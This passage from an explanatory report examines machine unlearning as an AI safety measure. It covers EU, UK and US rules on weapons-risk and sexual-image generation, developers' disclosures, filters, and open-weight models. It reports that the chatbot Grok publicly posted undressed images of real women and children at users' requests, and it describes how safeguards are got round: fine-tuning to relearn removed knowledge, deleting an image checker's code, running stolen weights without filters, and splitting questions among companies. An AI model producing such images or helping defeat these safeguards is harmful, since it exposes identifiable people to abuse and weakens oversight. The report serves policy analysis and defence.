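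Calling removal a "fiction" is too strong if a developer is willing to retrain, and leaving a song out of the next model may matter more once the old one is retired. But the promise "We will remove your song" is ambiguous. It could mean deleting the audio file, leaving it out of the next training run, blocking outputs that resemble it or withdrawing every model that learned from it. A musician who wants those models withdrawn needs a clause that says so, with a deadline and a way to verify it. The clause should also cover copies of the weights that the developer has given to other companies, because the developer may be unable to recall them.

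## Do safety rules call for unlearning, and what do developers do in practice?

Most safety rules set a goal and let developers choose the method. The EU gives examples of safeguards for generative AI in its code of practice and in a new ban on systems that make sexual images without consent, but neither list includes unlearning. Developers could still use unlearning to comply with some rules, depending on whether the rule concerns a model's abilities, its release or the pictures that people post.

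### The EU code's safety chapter

The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The chairs who drafted it assumed that these obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

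Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of the public and loss of human control over a model. When they look for other risks, they must also draw on a longer list of examples, which includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives examples of safeguards from every stage of a model's life, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and answers, and limiting access to vetted users at first. The list ends with "other emerging safety mitigations", which could include unlearning. It also encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, which is what researchers hoped to achieve with RMU.

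The code requires any safeguard to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to undo its safeguards. Evaluators must also match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. For an open-weight model, these rules come close to requiring a relearning test. A developer that relied on RMU could not just report a low score on hazardous questions, because a little further training brings most of the knowledge back.

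Signatories to the code have to set limits, usually on what a model can do, and hold back or restrict a model that exceeds them. They don't have to show that the model matches one trained without the hazardous data. They must also describe all their safety measures, and the limitations of each, to the AI Office. A signatory that used unlearning on a covered model would therefore have to tell the office, even if it said little publicly.

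### The EU ban on sexual images without consent

An amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It has no exemption for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

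The ban covers providers who intend their system to make such images. It also covers providers who don't, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This second case brings general-purpose image generators within the ban's scope.

Euronews (2026) reported in May that large developers would have to build permanent safety blocks into their core software. The final text is looser. According to its introductory notes, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to make such images. The suggested safeguards are data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output controls, and abuse reporting. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The model may still be able to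 make the images, provided that the system around it reliably stops users from getting them.

A developer could offer concept erasure as one of these safeguards, but erasing all nudity would block more than the ban does. The ban allows nude images if the person shown consents or if nobody in them is identifiable, and it also allows for medical uses.

Lawyers at Paul, Weiss advise companies to prioritize filtering training data and using classifiers to check prompts and outputs. The Commission should provide more detail, as it is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

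### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, had shown the problem on a large scale. Around the start of 2026, users replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Both investigations concerned the company's conduct and the spread of images on its platform, and did not depend on what Grok's weights contained.

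xAI first limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers. It then announced that it would block Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Both steps changed who could use the tool and what it would do for them, and neither required the model to forget anything.

Many of the women objected to pictures of themselves in bikinis, but the later EU ban excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A system that fully complied with the ban could therefore still produce some of the images that caused the outcry, though other laws may cover them.

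### British and American law

In the United Kingdom, by contrast, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes programs and electronic information, so it can cover a file of model weights. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the official online edition lists the offence as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

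The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt ordinary models and won't criminalise AI developers. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes a web page with links to models that offenders had trained on the likenesses of 128 named victims. Adapting an open-weight generator in this way is a real-world relearning attack. If the original developer had removed the relevant concepts, the offender might need more images and more time, but the offence does not require developers to remove them.

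Other parts of the Act deal with intimate images of adults. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), they introduce a duty on platforms to take down such images within 48 hours, and new offences for intimate-image generators that apply to both companies and individuals. The Home Office issued police guidance on those offences in October, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The Act also requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

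The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. Unlearning can't satisfy that duty, because changing a model doesn't remove a picture that someone has already posted.

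| Rule | What it mainly addresses | Status in December 2026 | Could unlearning help a company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Training data, model, outputs and access | Voluntary, but the AI Office can enforce the Act behind it | Yes, if it withstands attack |
| EU ban on sexual images without consent | Release and use of AI systems | In force since 2 December | Partly, alongside other safeguards |
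| UK offence on abuse-image generators | Making, possessing and supplying specialised models | Enacted, listed as not yet in force | No |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing and hosting images | In force, with platform duties since May 2026 | No |

Laws against abuse images also make unlearning harder to verify. Researchers normally test the removal of nudity by generating thousands of pictures and counting how many still contain it. A developer that tested for child sexual abuse material this way could commit a crime with each abuse image the model produced. The British Act therefore lets ministers authorise organisations to possess such generators for testing, and the EU ban does not rule out testing where national law permits it. Without permission, a developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as separate tests for nudity and for pictures of children, which can't show whether the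 model would combine the two.

### What developers disclose

A company's safety framework sets out what it plans to do about severe risks, and its system card or model card reports what it did for a particular model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated between April and September 2025.

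Model cards from 2025 describe several methods. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it added classifiers that check prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI filtered some of this material out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model released in August, and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI also trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what an attacker could achieve. This tested what the model could learn, which matters more for an open-weight model than whether it refuses.

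OpenAI mostly uses refusals to handle artists' styles. Its March 2025 system card for image generation in GPT-4o describes a refusal triggered when a user asks for the style of a living artist. The company still allowed the styles of whole studios, and users promptly posted many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli on social media. This kind of rule depends on what the user asks for, so the model may still have learned the style of an artist it won't imitate by name.

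OpenAI's video generator Sora shows how quickly such a rule can change. When the company launched the Sora 2 app on 30 September 2025, rights holders who didn't want their characters to appear had to opt out. Videos of famous cartoon characters spread immediately. On 3 October, chief executive Sam Altman promised rights holders more detailed control, closer to an opt-in system. In December, Disney and OpenAI announced a deal to let users make videos with more than 200 Disney characters.

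A company can change filters and refusals in days, while retraining a video model takes far longer. Filters and refusals can also be reversed, which is a commercial advantage. If OpenAI had removed Mickey Mouse from the Sora model itself in October, it would have had to retrain the model to generate him before it could use a licence.

### Does anyone use unlearning in a released model?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists "targeted unlearning" among ways to limit a model's abilities, alongside data filtering and distillation. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest American AI developers. The report describes limiting abilities as a common type of safeguard, but this doesn't show that the Forum's members use each method listed.

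A few weeks later, in July 2025, four academic experts discussed unlearning with data protection regulators at a meeting summarised by Gray and Smith (2025) in *Technologist Roundtable*. The group agreed that developers were not routinely using retraining or approximate unlearning, and that most had chosen filters. The reasons included cost and the fact that information in a model is "tangled up", so removing knowledge about bioweapons might make the model worse at science in general or even at writing essays.

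They also discussed saving up requests until a company next retrains its model. This would spread the cost, but a company may prefer to keep updating an old base model rather than train a new one. Each batch of deletions could also weaken the new model in ways that customers notice.

This evidence is useful, but it is more than a year old, and two of the four researchers, Feder Cooper and Ken Liu, also helped write the sceptical paper by Bogen and colleagues. It concerns routine use, so it doesn't rule out individual cases.

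The answer also depends partly on how unlearning is defined. In 2025, the German company Black Forest Labs published the weights of its picture-editing model FLUX.1 Kontext. The model card describes several rounds of further training to inhibit certain behaviours and concepts, so that the model would be less likely to produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Many researchers would call this concept erasure. The company presents it as a safety measure and does not claim that the model matches one trained without the relevant data. It is not unlearning under the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend.

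Refusal training raises the same difficulty, because it changes the weights to stop certain answers, as negative preference optimisation does, but companies call it alignment. Counting only the developers that use the word "unlearning" would therefore miss some that do much the same thing.

### Why a filter must recognise what it blocks

A company can check images by comparing each one with digital fingerprints of known images, or by running a classifier trained to recognise a kind of content.

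Digital fingerprints work well for detecting copies. British police hold a database of millions of known abuse images, and border officers can scan a phone for matches in about 15 seconds. But the government acknowledges in its factsheet that the scan can't detect abuse images that aren't yet in the database. A generator normally produces new pictures, so a company that wants to block abusive ones before anyone sees them needs a classifier.

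The classifier has to learn the concept it blocks, as does any filter that blocks Spider-Man. A text classifier must recognise instructions for a nerve agent in other languages, in paraphrase and perhaps in code. If the model can express the concept in ways the classifier can't recognise, a user may be able to get an answer that the classifier misses. Removing the concept from the whole system, including the classifier, would therefore remove the means of blocking it.

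A classifier returns a score instead of a picture or a recipe, and a company can keep it on its own servers, so knowledge of nerve agents is much less useful to an attacker in a filter than in a chatbot. But this arrangement shows that safety authorities want some models to keep the concept, as long as users can't access it.

### Harmless outputs and harmful uses

Even a perfect filter checks only the content that passes through it, and harm can depend on how people use or combine that content. A realistic picture of a politician in a hospital bed could illustrate a novel, or someone could post it as news just before an election. A chemist's questions about a solvent, a temperature and a piece of glassware may each be ordinary, while the answers together complete a dangerous procedure. The user can also split the questions among three companies, so that none sees them all.

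Bogen and colleagues compare generative AI with the personal computer, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a Broadway musical. They argue that controlling how people use generative AI by controlling its outputs would require anticipating what people will do with those outputs in a potentially infinite number of contexts, and that no technical method can do this alone.

Companies that run their own models can look for patterns that a single output wouldn't reveal. For example, they can notice and close an account that uploads hundreds of photographs of the same woman. The EU ban lists usage restrictions and abuse detection as examples of safeguards for this reason. Such monitoring reduces users' privacy, and it works only while the company can see what its users are doing.

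### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model loses that control on release. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a checker that blanked out nude images, but users could disable it with a small change to the code. The licence for FLUX.1 Kontext requires people to use a filter or check pictures by hand, but someone who intends to break the law can ignore it.

Changing the weights is therefore more attractive for open models, but users can change them again. They can train the model on a few images or documents, round its weights, or combine it with small add-on files trained by others. A determined user could probably undo most unlearning, and enough further training overcomes even data filtering.

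The developer also can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights. Under the EU code, companies should restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable, but they can't recall copies already downloaded to thousands of private computers. One of the code's suggestions is to delay publishing the weights, which gives the company time to find problems while it can still fix them.

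Under the EU ban, safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification", but it is unclear what counts as significant. Deleting a filter from a program hardly seems to. If the Commission agrees, the developer of an open-weight image generator may need protection in the weights themselves, and concept erasure would be one of the few ways to add it to a finished model. Further training is harder to classify because it once required expertise, but hobbyists can now do it at home with ready-made tools. If it counts as significant modification, erasure that stops ordinary prompts might be enough, but otherwise very few safeguards would be.

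### Unlearning as one layer among several

Unlearning can be useful even if it doesn't work alone, because every other safeguard sometimes fails. One expert at the July 2025 meeting argued that the information a model stores matters, whatever the model normally outputs, because users can get round filters. Closed models face some of the same danger as open ones, since someone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters.

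The benefit of adding a layer can be written as

P(harmful output reaches user) = P(model produces it) × P(filter misses it, given that the model produces it)

In tests of the erasure method PARSE, direct prompts for nudity succeeded 65.2% of the time before the edit and 2.1% afterwards. Suppose that users make a million such attempts and a filter misses 1% of nude pictures. The filter alone would let through 6,520 nude pictures, erasure alone would let through 21,000, and the two together would let through 210.

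That calculation assumes that the filter works equally well on the pictures that survive erasure. It may do worse, because unusual prompts that get past the edit may also produce unusual pictures that confuse the filter. If the filter missed 20% of them, 4,200 would get through, and erasure would have cut the total by only about a third. For an open-weight model without a filter, all 21,000 would reach users. If a user retrained that model until the concept came back completely, the number would be 652,000, the same as with no erasure or filter.

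Critics reply that adding unlearning as an extra layer can damage neighbouring knowledge that doctors, teachers and security staff need. This damage affects every user, while a filter affects only the requests it blocks. Bogen and colleagues also worry about the expectations the word creates. A regulator who hears that a model has "unlearned" bioweapons may relax demands for monitoring or access controls too soon.

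For a chatbot that a company runs itself, the critics of unlearning have the stronger argument at present. A filter is easier to improve and reverse, and the company can combine it with monitoring. The case for unlearning is stronger when the weights will leave the company's control, but unlearning is worthwhile there only if it survives further training, and few methods have done so.
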